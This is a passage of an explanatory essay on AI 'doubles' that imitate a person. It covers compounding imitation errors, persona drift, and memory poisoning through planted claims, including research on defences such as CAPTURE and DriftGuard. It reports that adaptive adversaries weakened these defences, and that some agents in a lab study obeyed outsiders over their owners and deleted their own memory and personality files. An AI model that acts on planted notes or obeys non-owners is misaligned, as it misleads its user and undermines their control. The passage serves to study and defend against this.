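A double's voice is evidence that it chose as its person would only if it sounds more like that person when it does so than when it doesn't. Suppose Keane's double makes the choice she would in 80% of its emails, and sounds like her 95% of the time both when it makes her choice and when it doesn't. Then 80% of the emails that sound like her contain her choice, the same share as among all its emails, so recognizing her dry joke at the end of an email doesn't help her sister judge whether Keane would have made that choice.

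The double's writing style would help reveal bad judgement if both failed in the same places. When Keane's records don't cover a situation, the base model has to supply both the decision and the wording, and a sudden change to bland, polite prose could show that this has happened. Wang and colleagues found that prompted models do change style in this way. Fine-tuning probably makes the change much less noticeable, because a model that has learned to leave out the greeting can do so in any email, including one that accepts a job she would refuse.

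In some messages, manner and decision are hard to separate. If Keane always turns down difficult clients gently, a curt refusal would be the wrong choice as well as the wrong style, so a double that has learned her manner has learned something relevant to her decisions. For most consequential decisions, though, a convincing voice is very weak evidence that the double has chosen correctly, and it gives readers one less reason to check. The evidence for this effect on checking is indirect, since these studies measured which texts readers preferred or recognised, not how many wrong decisions they accepted.

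Keane could protect herself by checking her double's decision before reading the message it wrote. If the double first showed her a line saying "accepts the Rotterdam job, starting in March", she would stop it at once. She might take longer to notice the same decision in a four-line email that sounded just like her.

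## Whether a double stays faithful over long use when nobody interferes

Suppose Keane checks her double's decisions for a month, finds nothing wrong and stops looking. A year later it may be choosing differently from her, even if nobody has tampered with it. One wrong decision could have led it into a situation that her records don't cover, where further mistakes are more likely. Or the model could have stopped answering in character as Keane during long use. Researchers have studied compounding mistakes mainly in games and simulated robots, and loss of character mainly in AI assistants and invented people, so applying their results to a personal double takes some guesswork.

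### How one mistake leads to another

Say the double promises a client that Keane will inspect a roof on Friday, when she will be away. The client hires a crane for the day, then writes to ask who will pay for it. Keane has never broken a promise like this, so her archive contains no reply to such an email. The double has to rely on the base model's prediction of what an engineer would write, and it might offer to pay. Then it has to explain the offer to her firm, which she has also never had to do.

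Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly such errors can multiply. Ordinary imitation learning trains a copy on situations that the demonstrator got into, but once the copy acts alone, its own choices affect which situations it meets. Suppose it chooses wrongly with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations, and faces T decisions that can each cost at most 1. Its expected total cost can then exceed the demonstrator's by as much as

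T²ε

Roughly speaking, each of the T decisions has a chance ε of being the first mistake, and a first mistake can spoil up to T decisions.

For 100 decisions and a 1% error rate, the bound on the extra loss is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total loss over 100 decisions can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. If mistakes didn't lead to other mistakes, the expected extra loss would be at most 100 × 0.01 = 1. The copy would need an error rate of one in 10,000 to bring the first bound down to 1.

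The bound describes the worst case, but some fairly ordinary tasks are also bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes in one sequence-prediction problem:

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)<sup>T+1</sup>]/(4ε) + 1/2

Keane's diary could produce the same numbers. Suppose she visits two building sites in alternate weeks, and her double chooses each week's site by checking where she went last. If it slips once, it will send her to the wrong site every week until a second slip corrects the error. With a 1% chance of a slip each week, the formula gives about 29 wrong visits in 100 weeks.

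Many mistakes are easier to correct than that. Let *u* be the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. Ross and his co-authors proved that the extra cost over T decisions is then at most *u*Tε, if ε is the error rate in the situations the copy itself gets into. If no mistake adds more than three decisions' worth of cost (*u* = 3), 100 decisions at a 1% error rate add at most 3. An email that gives the wrong day has a small *u*, while accepting the Rotterdam job has a large one because Keane would have a lot to undo however well she handled it.

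### Teaching the double what to do after a mistake

Keane's archive shows how she handles her own situations, so someone has to ask her about the ones her double creates. The method that Ross and colleagues proposed, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), does this in rounds:

1. Train a copy on the demonstrator's own record.
2. Let the copy act, and note every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those situations.
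4. Add the answers to the record, train a new copy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The builder keeps whichever copy does best in testing. After enough rounds, one of the copies will have an extra cost that grows in proportion to T instead of T², as long as single mistakes are recoverable and some available model can learn the demonstrator's answers. In experiments, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

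With DAgger, Keane would have to say what she would write to the client with the crane. An imitator that asks when it is unsure would question her only where its hypotheses disagreed, whereas DAgger also covers situations where the copy is confidently wrong. DAgger would take a lot of her time, though. The builder would probably also want to run the early rounds on drafts and simulated clients, so that nobody hires a crane because of the copy's mistakes, but real clients might react differently from simulated ones.

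### When mistakes need not compound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that training can sometimes avoid the quadratic growth without asking the person being copied any questions. Their proof considers whole runs of decisions. Until the copy and its person first disagree, they face the same situations, so the probability ρ that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. If R is the largest possible difference in outcome between two runs, the copy does worse than its person by at most Rρ on average.

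A 1% error rate over 100 decisions is compatible with very different values of ρ. If all the errors fall in the same few runs, ρ could be as low as 1%. If they fall independently, ρ is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Foster and colleagues proved that standard training on log-probabilities brings ρ down as the number of recorded runs *n* increases. This limits the extra cost to

8R ln(2N/δ)/*n*

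where N is the number of candidate rules for the person's behaviour and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates, 1,400 recorded runs and δ at 5%, the limit is about a tenth of R, whether each run has ten decisions or a thousand.

The formula is hard to apply to a double because it assumes that the person always does the same thing in the same situation. If she acts partly at random, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of their length, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The kidney studies suggest that people do vary in this way when choices are hard.

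The candidates must also include one that is exactly right. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when none is, the same kind of training can produce a model whose output gets worse as it gets longer. A double's candidates almost never include an exactly right one, because the double doesn't receive some of the information Keane bases her decisions on, such as how her father seemed at breakfast.

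The number of runs also matters. An exchange of emails about a site visit is a complete run, and Keane's archive may hold hundreds of them, but her whole career is only one run. The result is therefore most reassuring for short exchanges that she has had many times before. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs didn't make the copies worse, but the demonstrators were trained programs that could supply as many runs as the researchers wanted.

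They also proved that, under their conditions, questioning the demonstrator as DAgger does brings no general improvement when the same weights are used at every step, as in a language model. Doubles often violate those conditions, so DAgger may still be useful for them.

### Characters that fade

A double could also stop resembling Keane even if none of its mistakes led to others. In 2024, Li and colleagues (a different team from the one that simulated consumers) had copies of LLaMA-2-70B, a language model from 2023, talk to each other. The model departed significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds. They suggested that the instructions describing the character had less and less influence as the conversation grew.

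Newer models can still lose a character in this way. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the role of students with ADHD telling a friend about their day at school. The study ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, judge models that were not shown the character's instructions scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 on an established questionnaire for observers.

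| What the model received during the conversation | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, on a fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when the score had shifted | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description again, on a fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description again, when the score had shifted | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
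| Instructions about particular behaviours, when the score had shifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminders triggered by a measured change worked no better overall than scheduled ones. Their content mattered more. The 87% probably overstates how well the specific instructions worked, though, because another model wrote them to restore the simulated student's scores on the same questionnaire the researchers used to measure success. The target was also the student's own first score, so the experiment can show that a character changed but not whether it became less like a real student.

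If Keane's double faded in the same way, it might firmly refuse the Rotterdam job at first but become more open to it as the recruiter kept writing. Asking the double about itself might not reveal this change. Leins and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models kept answering direct questions in character while drifting out of character in open conversation.

Other experiments found changes that didn't keep growing. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of people working with AI coding agents, some more than 2,000 messages long. At various points, the researchers copied a session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then deleted the copy so that the question couldn't affect the work. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but pick Python after hours of debugging.

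A judge model scored how well each answer kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant, from 0 to 3. On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after meaningless text of the same length. In tests of Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the shift was present a tenth of the way through and shrank slightly afterwards. Replacing earlier parts of the session with a summary, as coding agents do when a session grows too long, made almost no difference. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the average shift was 0.165 points on the main judge's scores but indistinguishable from zero on two judges' combined scores. Newer models also varied widely, with Claude Opus 5 shifting by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

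How far a model drifts seems to depend on the subject of the conversation as well as its length. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how close a model's activations stayed to the state they are usually in when it acts as an assistant. They tested three open-weight models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to that state when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user was in emotional difficulty or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to that state, which suggests that the models were mostly responding to that message.

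If doubles react similarly, Keane's might be steady when the subject is beams and least predictable when her sister writes in distress about their father, which is also when a wrong answer would hurt most. But a double could move away from the assistant's usual state without moving away from Keane, and the experiment didn't compare the assistant with a particular person.

Other AI systems can also change how a model talks, without anyone intending it. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one for and one against. They used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies tended to end up in a region characteristic of that model. When two different models debated, each usually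 moved towards the other's region. GPT-4.1 nano went about two-thirds of the way on average, and Claude Haiku about a quarter.

The positions they defended sometimes changed too. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they had started on, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok kept its strong stance throughout. A double that regularly negotiates with other companies' agents might therefore pick up some of their habits, and how easily would depend on its base model.

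None of these experiments on slips of character copied a real person. Du and colleagues did use real people's messages and posts in parts of *TwinVoice*, and found that models imitated style well but failed to keep memories and opinions consistent. But their tests didn't follow individual doubles through months of use.

A researcher could do that by adapting a measure from *SPASM* (2026). *SPASM* asks simulated characters about their concerns, feelings and motives before and during a conversation, then calculates how far apart the answers are in meaning. This could detect that Keane's double had begun to give a conventional reason for staying in Cork, even if it still wrote like her. But it would be better to compare the double's later answers with Keane's own, because its first answer might already be wrong.

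### When the persona drops out altogether

The most abrupt failure happened to Paul, an always-on personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes how Paul's user greeted it one day and it replied as though Paul were somebody else. The agent had just been through a series of "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt it to check whether it has anything to do. Fraile Navarro first suspected that these repetitive exchanges had worn the persona away.

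The agent lost the persona because the software sent the description of Paul only when a session began and left it out whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history remained. When he reproduced this fault, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for example by ignoring the user or treating Paul as a third party. It failed in none of 20 sessions when the description was re-sent every time. Increasing the number of heartbeats from 1 to 15 didn't make failure more likely. The agent also didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions where it had just had a long exchange with a person instead of a heartbeat, so a conversation could keep the persona going for a while.

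The failure was easy to miss. When the user objected, the agent went back to normal conversation in 13 of 37 cases. Fraile Navarro then asked who was speaking. Only 1 of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered answered as Paul, and most of the others said they were Claude. All 17 agents that had received the description throughout answered as Paul.

Keane's double could fail in the same way after a software update. It would still have her messages, so it could discuss the Rotterdam offer sensibly, but it might do so as a helpful assistant that has read about Keane, and it might well point out that a third more pay is a lot of money. This is a guess, because Fraile Navarro tested who the agent said it was, not what it decided, and used a single model and an invented persona. The fault is easy to fix by re-sending the description every time.

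### Holding a model to the wrong character

Ding and colleagues found that a remedy for drift in ordinary assistants, a short exchange inserted after a long session, restored the usual assistant manner in nearly all the models they tested. Part of the exchange reads "You are an AI assistant. You don't have aesthetic preferences", and it goes on to deny that the model has any continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. A double that followed this would be a poor copy of anyone. They also found that the exchange repaired the format of answers no better than a similar one that didn't mention the model's character, so some of its effect probably comes from the interruption itself.

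Lu and colleagues intervened in the activations directly, with a method called activation capping. Let *v* be the direction that leads towards the assistant's usual state, and τ the lowest acceptable position along it. At certain layers of the model, the method replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position. If the minimum is 5 and the model is at 3, the method moves it up to 5, and if the model is at 7, nothing changes. This reduced harmful replies to prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character by nearly 60%, without making it worse at tests of ability.

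Nobody has tried pushing a double toward the model's assistant state, but doing so would probably make the double less like its person. When researchers pushed models away from that state, the models took on assigned identities more readily. Told to be an economist, Qwen normally explained that it was a language model, but after the push it said it had been born in São Paulo.

The damage might be uneven. In one of the three models, "engineer" was among the roles closest to the assistant end of the range, while traits such as irreverence and flippancy tended to be at the other end. A capped double might answer questions about beams much as before but stop joking as Keane does. It is harder to guess whether the double would still refuse the Rotterdam job.

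Leaving a double uncapped also carries a risk, because models further from the assistant state were more likely to answer harmful requests. This depended heavily on the role. A model playing a demon gave harmful answers more often than one playing an angel, though the two were about equally far from the assistant state. A builder with access to the model's activations could instead try to keep them near a direction computed for Keane, but there is no evidence yet that this would preserve her choices.

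For now, it seems better to remind a double who its person is than to remind it that it is an assistant. Leins and colleagues' results suggest repeating the full description of the person, or correcting whatever has started to fade. Keane's own emails could show which habits to correct.

### When a double learns from its own messages

Keane will change over the years, so her builder will want to keep updating the double from her recent mail. But the double wrote some of that mail, so the records will come to contain decisions she never made, even if no outsider adds anything false to them.

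Suppose again that Keane agrees to 40% of requests for weekend site visits, but that this time her double's drafts never sway her. The double agrees five percentage points more often than the records it learned from, perhaps because its base model is too obliging. At each update, the builder trains it only on messages sent since the last one. If the double writes a fraction *f* of those messages, the share of acceptances in the records eventually settles at

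0.40 + 0.05*f*/(1 − *f*)

If the double writes half of the messages, the share of acceptances in the records settles at 45% and the double accepts 50% of requests. If it writes nine-tenths, the share in the records reaches 85% and the double accepts 90%. If it writes all of them, its acceptance rate rises by five points at every update until it accepts everything. Keane's own messages stop the error from growing, but she writes fewer of them as she hands over more work.

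A memory store could have a similar problem without any retraining. If the double wrongly agrees to a Saturday visit, its own email may be the closest match to the next request, and the search would then return it as an example of what Keane does.

All of this is conjecture, because nobody seems to have measured such a loop in a double of a real person. The nearest experiments give it mixed support. Ko and Geiping mention a study in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own text until it alternated between two versions, so feeding a model its own output can narrow what it produces. But in their own experiments, models that discussed a topic with copies of themselves, with no side assigned, didn't simply become more extreme. More heartbeats didn't make Paul more likely to fail, and in the coding sessions the shift didn't grow with time. These experiments lasted only for single conversations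 or sessions and didn't change the models' weights, so they don't rule out slower changes through repeated updates.

Updating can also help a double stay in character. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a "personal digital twin" that revises a 22-dimension personality profile as it talks and regularly refreshes a summary in its memory. In role play over 100 turns, it kept to its persona better than a model with fixed instructions, and its traits also drifted less for most of the base models tested. That is encouraging for long conversations, but 100 turns might cover only a fortnight of Keane's email.

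A builder could avoid most of the loop by marking every message the double wrote and leaving those messages out of later updates. Keane's corrections should stay in, because when she rewrites a draft, she shows the double what she would do in a situation it may have helped to create. This is the information DAgger collects from a demonstrator. A draft she sends unread looks the same in her sent mail as one she has checked, so the builder would also need a record of which drafts she opened.

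## Whether outsiders can change a double's picture of its person

Keane's double also reads text that neither of them wrote, including clients' emails, shared files and web pages, and some of it will be about her. If the double has a persistent memory and reads in a file that Nora is open to working abroad these days, it may store this as a fact and accept the next offer from Rotterdam. The sentence could be a planted claim, a false statement about her wishes that someone else put where the double would read it, or it could reflect a genuine revision, a real change in what she wants. A double that ignored everything that contradicted its notes would be hard to fool, but it would never learn that she had changed.

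Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, study this problem in AI assistants that remember their users. They describe four situations in which an assistant might read something that contradicts its notes. For Keane they could look like this:

| Situation | What has happened | What the double should do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed mind | Her sister has moved in with their father, and Keane would now like to work abroad | Replace the old note |
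| Change of context | She would spend a fortnight on a site abroad but still wouldn't move | Keep the note and add an exception |
| Sarcasm | After a week of rain, she wrote that she would leave for Rotterdam tomorrow | Leave the note alone |
| Planted claim | A recruiter wrote the sentence | Leave the note alone, and be wary of the file |

The double may receive much the same sentence in all four cases. Hossain and colleagues assume an adversary who can write some of the text the assistant is given and knows how its defences work, but can't edit its memory, retrain it or pose as the user. The companies that supply and host a double can edit and retrain it, so defences designed against such an adversary don't protect Keane from them.

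### Judging a claim by its timing and source

Two simple rules are common. An assistant can believe whatever it read most recently, or it can believe only what reaches it directly from the user. Hossain and colleagues proved a limit on these rules and on any other that looks only at a claim's source and at how long ago something last supported the old belief:

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine revisions rejected ≥ 1 − δ

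Here δ measures how well timing and source alone distinguish planted claims from genuine revisions. It is 0 if the two look identical and 1 if they never overlap. More exactly, δ is the largest difference, across all possible groups of timings and sources, between the share of genuine revisions and the share of planted claims that fall into the group, when the adversary blends in as well as possible.

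Any such rule amounts to choosing a group of timings and sources to trust. By the definition of δ, the share of genuine revisions that fall into that group can exceed the share of the best-disguised planted claims that do by at most δ. If the rule accepts 10% of those planted claims and δ is 0.3, it can accept at most 40% of genuine revisions.

Suppose that 40% of Keane's real changes of mind reach her double in messages she writes herself, and the rest in minutes and files that other people write. Suppose also that 10% of planted claims arrive in her messages, because she sometimes pastes text from elsewhere. If timing doesn't help distinguish real changes from planted claims, δ is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A double that relies only on her messages will accept 10% of the planted claims and miss 60% of her real changes. If it relies on everything it receives, it will miss none of her changes but accept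 every planted claim.

Hossain and colleagues checked the limit on 480 pairs of simulated histories. Each pair contained one genuine revision and one planted claim, matched by topic, kind of preference and point in the conversation. For these planted claims the measured distance was 0.335, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 66.5%. A filter that trusted only the user's own channel accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine revisions, which together almost exactly equal that minimum. The minimum would have been higher if the planted claims had been harder to distinguish from genuine revisions.

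### Using the history, or asking

Two claims from the same source after the same interval can still deserve different treatment. For example, a claim about Keane working abroad is easier to believe if she has spent the past month reading about Dutch building regulations. It also matters whether she has changed this preference before and whether other evidence supports the change.

Against a given adversary, the best rule that uses the whole history does at least as well as the best rule that uses only timing and source, because it can ignore the extra information. It does better whenever the history separates claims that look alike by timing and source. Hossain and colleagues trained a separate model to do this on the matched pairs, and it was right 83.5% of the time, averaged over planted and genuine claims. Its two error rates therefore add up to about 33%, half the minimum for a rule that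 sees only timing and source. But the adversary in this test was fixed, and one who had read Keane's correspondence could write claims that fitted her history too.

The limit applies only to rules that decide from the evidence they already have, and asking Keane gives the double new evidence. Suppose that planted claims and genuine revisions are equally common and δ is 0.3. The best rule based on timing and source will then be wrong at least 35% of the time. Asking Keane about every claim would lower that to 8% if her answers were right 92% of the time, as the simulated users' were. This is worth doing if an interruption is less than about a quarter as bad for her as a wrong decision.

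Planted claims are probably much rarer than that in most people's files, so a double that asked every time would mostly be questioning Keane about real changes. Asking makes more sense when the evidence is unclear or the decision is important. The double also has to be sure that Keane herself is answering. Hossain and colleagues assume that the adversary can't tamper with the reply, and they admit that their result is partly circular, because they define a genuine revision partly by what the user confirms. Keane gave two friends opposite answers about the care home in one week, so even if her reply shows that she is the one speaking, it may be weaker evidence of what she will want next month.

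### How well the defences worked

Hossain and colleagues also call their system CAPTURE. When it reads something about the user, it can keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, set the claim aside, or ask. It normally asks at most once in 12 turns.

The system also stores stable values, preferences tied to a particular setting, and passing goals in separate layers, which fade exponentially at daily rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. After nine days without further support, a stable value keeps about 91% of its strength, before an adjustment that the system learns. A preference tied to a setting keeps 41%, and a passing goal 1%. The system replaces a stable value only after repeated evidence that it attributes to the user with high confidence, so one sentence in a file shouldn't be enough to overwrite Keane's wish to stay near her father. A claim that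 the system sets aside can't affect any response, and it expires after two weeks unless something supports it. More than half of the planted claims that CAPTURE blocked ended this way.

The main test used 480 histories of 96 simulated users. The table's second row describes a memory that kept old versions but always acted on the newest claim. The fourth row describes a neural network that learned from the same labelled examples as CAPTURE but stored all its notes in a single layer.

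| Method | Planted claims that changed a response | Genuine revisions followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints stored as preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent-first memory | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Newest claim replaces the old one | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Source filter | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Network with the same training | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Recent-first memory followed the most genuine revisions but was also the easiest to fool. The source filter was much safer, but it missed about a quarter of the genuine revisions. CAPTURE did better than the filter on all three measures. Most of its advantage over the simple rules seems to come from training on labelled examples, because the network with the same training came close. (These percentages can't go into the formula above, because the planted claims and the genuine revisions came from unmatched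 histories.)

The first column also understates how often planted claims got into memory, because a stored claim affects a response only when it is relevant. Planted claims entered CAPTURE's usable memory 18.8% of the time and recent-first memory 69.0% of the time. A double could store a false note about Keane for months before anyone asked a question that exposed it.

The source filter let through 4.8% of claims in outside documents, slightly fewer than CAPTURE's 7.0%. It did much worse when the user had copied someone else's words into the conversation, letting through 43.6% compared with CAPTURE's 17.5%. Professionals like Keane forward and quote other people's text all day, so their doubles would face this problem constantly.

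CAPTURE lost its security lead over the source filter when the adversary knew the system and tailored claims to it. This adversary's claims succeeded 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE, up from 11.5% without tailoring, and 22.1% of the time against the source filter, a difference small enough to be chance. CAPTURE still followed more genuine revisions than the source filter did. Twelve outside testers who knew nothing about CAPTURE's design also wrote 240 planted claims, of which 18.3% worked on CAPTURE and 26.3% on the source filter.

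Gradual changes are especially hard to catch. About a fifth of the planted claims that got past CAPTURE repeatedly suggested a small shift, which looks like a person slowly changing her mind. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories*, a researcher's account of 2,614 simulated attacks in Homeland Security News Wire, reports that slow attacks could pass checks that looked at one step at a time and show their effects only in later interactions. Keane would be more likely to notice such a change by comparing her double's notes with those from six months earlier than by approving each new note as it came in.

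### Real histories and simulated users

In the simulated histories, a computer program set when each user's preferences changed, and language models wrote the text. Every revision was therefore either genuine or not, which may not be true of a real person's. People labelled what the assistant should do for 720 events without seeing the program's labels, and their labels matched the program's 83.6% of the time. Each history had only 12 to 20 events, fewer than the emails a busy engineer receives in a day.

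Hossain and colleagues also collected histories from 40 real people, who each had four to six sessions with an assistant over two to three weeks. The assistant had no lasting memory, so it couldn't shape their preferences by adapting to them. After each session, participants marked every preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context, or wrong. The researchers then replayed the histories to each system, adding six planted claims per person that the participants never saw.

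In the replay, planted claims changed CAPTURE's responses 12% of the time, compared with 15% for the source filter and 43% for recent-first memory. With so few people, the difference between CAPTURE and the source filter could easily be chance, since their plausible ranges are 7% to 18% and 9% to 22%. But CAPTURE adapted better to the participants. A judge model preferred its responses to those of an assistant with no memory 67.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the source filter.

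This is better evidence than the simulation, but it comes from recorded data. The researchers wrote the planted claims. When CAPTURE asked a question, the participant's stored label was used as the answer, so every answer was correct and the questions couldn't annoy anyone. Participants also couldn't correct the software when it missed a preference. A live trial would show whether people answer such questions carefully and whether they notice when a planted claim has succeeded.

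Another test shows that filtering too strictly can make a double miss real changes in its person's preferences. HorizonBench, which other researchers built, follows 360 simulated users whose preferences change over about six months, and it contains no planted claims. Recent-first memory handled the changed preferences correctly 79% of the time, CAPTURE 78%, and the source filter only 57%. If nobody ever tries to mislead Keane's double, a strict filter would mostly keep it out of date.

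All of these tests used assistants that adjust how they help a user, such as by giving briefer feedback or using a particular programming language. None of the tests compared an assistant's decisions with the user's own.

### Finding the note that changed an action

CAPTURE is meant to assess a claim before it reaches usable memory. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, look for harmful notes later, when an agent is about to act on them. They tested agents that use software tools to complete tasks, not doubles.

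To learn which notes do harm, they ran an agent twice from the same point in a task. One run used the original notes, and in the other a language model had rewritten a single note to remove anything suspicious. They counted the original note as harmful if rewriting it

- changed the agent's next action,
- stopped an attack that had succeeded,
- stopped the agent from breaking a rule, or
- let the agent complete a task it had failed.

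The researchers repeated each comparison three times and took the majority result. Rerunning every task for every note would be far too slow in normal use, so they trained a smaller model to predict the results from what is known before the agent acts.

The table shows how many harmful notes the detector caught when it was set to flag 10% of the harmless ones. In each case, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the strongest alternative was Claude Opus 5 given worked examples.

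| Test set | Share of notes that were harmful | DriftGuard caught | Claude Opus 5 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 56% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55% | 40% |

DriftGuard was clearly better, but roughly four in five of its warnings would be false because harmful notes are so rare. Out of 1,000 notes in MPBench, about 41 are harmful. DriftGuard would catch about 23 of them and also flag about 96 harmless ones. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the record of what the agent had done so far, which supports using that history.

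DriftGuard worked much better as a defence than these figures suggest. On three further test sets, three kinds of attack succeeded between 20% and 77% of the time without protection, and between 3% and 6% with DriftGuard. The agents also completed more of their tasks, and the checks added about a second and a half to each task. Pan and colleagues got these results by setting low risk thresholds, between 3% and 9%, for rewriting a note. A false alarm often does little harm because the rewriting is meant to keep the useful part of the note. But when they lowered the threshold so far that the system rewrote nearly every note, the agents completed far fewer tasks.

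False alarms could do more harm with a double. If Keane really has decided that she would work abroad, the note recording that should change what her double does next. DriftGuard estimates whether a suspicious part of a note would change an action, but it doesn't check whether the person has changed her mind. It might therefore soften or remove the note that matters most for her double. Pan and colleagues also changed only one note at a time, so their training data don't cover notes that do harm only in combination, and they don't guarantee that the method works on new kinds of attack.

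### Attempts on real assistants

Some companies have already tried to change what people's AI assistants remember. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that over 60 days its researchers found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or something similar. Most of these attempts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week laboratory study in which 20 AI researchers tested agents with email accounts and persistent memory. Some of the agents obeyed people who weren't their owners. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes cases from the study. In one, an outsider changed guidance that an agent's memory pointed to. In another, an outsider got an agent to delete its memory and personality files and take a new name.

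These cases show that the problem is real, but not how common it is. Microsoft counted attempts, and says that their success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. The laboratory study was designed to find single failures, so it gives no rates. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that attackers aren't yet using the technique broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. That is compatible with Microsoft's report, in which all the companies were legitimate businesses promoting themselves.

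A promotional recommendation planted in a double could still do a lot of damage, because Keane's clients might mistake it for her own judgement, just as they might if her firm had changed the double's instructions. Microsoft advises people to review their assistant's stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. Keane would probably spot a note saying that she wants to move abroad, but she might overlook one saying that she trusts a supplier she has used twice.

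### Changed choices and changed values

An outsider can change what a double chooses without changing the values it has learned. If someone wrongly tells Keane's double that her father has moved to Rotterdam, it might accept the job there because she wants to be near him, but it would refuse again once somebody corrected the mistake. A note saying that she now cares more about her career than her family could have a wider effect, changing many decisions that have nothing to do with Rotterdam.

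There is some evidence that stored notes can affect tasks where they shouldn't matter, even when nobody planted them. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had been given notes about unrelated traits, such as impatience or concern about cost. In all eight models, these notes made the agents choose worse tool settings, at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral notes. Telling the agents to be careful, or filtering the notes for relevance, didn't fully solve the problem. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that stored notes about a user also changed the reasoning models gave when answering open-ended requests for guidance. The effects were medium to large, but each test covered only one reply.

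A note that affected every decision for a year would look much like a changed value to anyone dealing with the double. The practical difference is whether deleting the note would bring back the old choices, and *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents that can modify themselves, gives one reason to doubt that it would. In one experiment, an agent stored 50 notes while running with an altered description of itself. When the researchers restored the original description, the agent's behaviour stayed nearly as far from the original as before. They suspect that the notes preserved the change. The evidence is weak because it comes from one run and the difference might partly reflect having any notes at all. If they are right, though, Keane would have to delete both the planted claim and whatever her double had written under its influence.

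*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) measured values more directly, in repeated conversations among simulated people. Few moved far from the positions they took in their first two conversations. With GPT-4o, the steadiest model, only 1.9% did, even by a strict definition. As a group, however, they ended up with different values from those the researchers had assigned. Nobody was trying to change them, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to planted claims. The paper also doesn't claim that such conversations resemble how real people's values develop.

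The experiments with planted claims show that outsiders can change an agent's responses and actions, sometimes long after the agent read the claim. They don't show a lasting change to the values in a real person's double. CAPTURE has a layer for stable values, but its tests measured whether a response followed the planted claim, not whether the user's other values had changed in the assistant's memory. Pan and colleagues likewise measured actions and completed tasks, not changes in values.

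A more convincing test would use the double of a real person who had consented. Researchers could give the double one false note about what she values, then compare its decisions with hers over several months on subjects the note doesn't mention. They could then delete the note and see whether the double's earlier choices returned. Those choices might not return if the double's builder had meanwhile retrained it on messages it wrote while the note was there.
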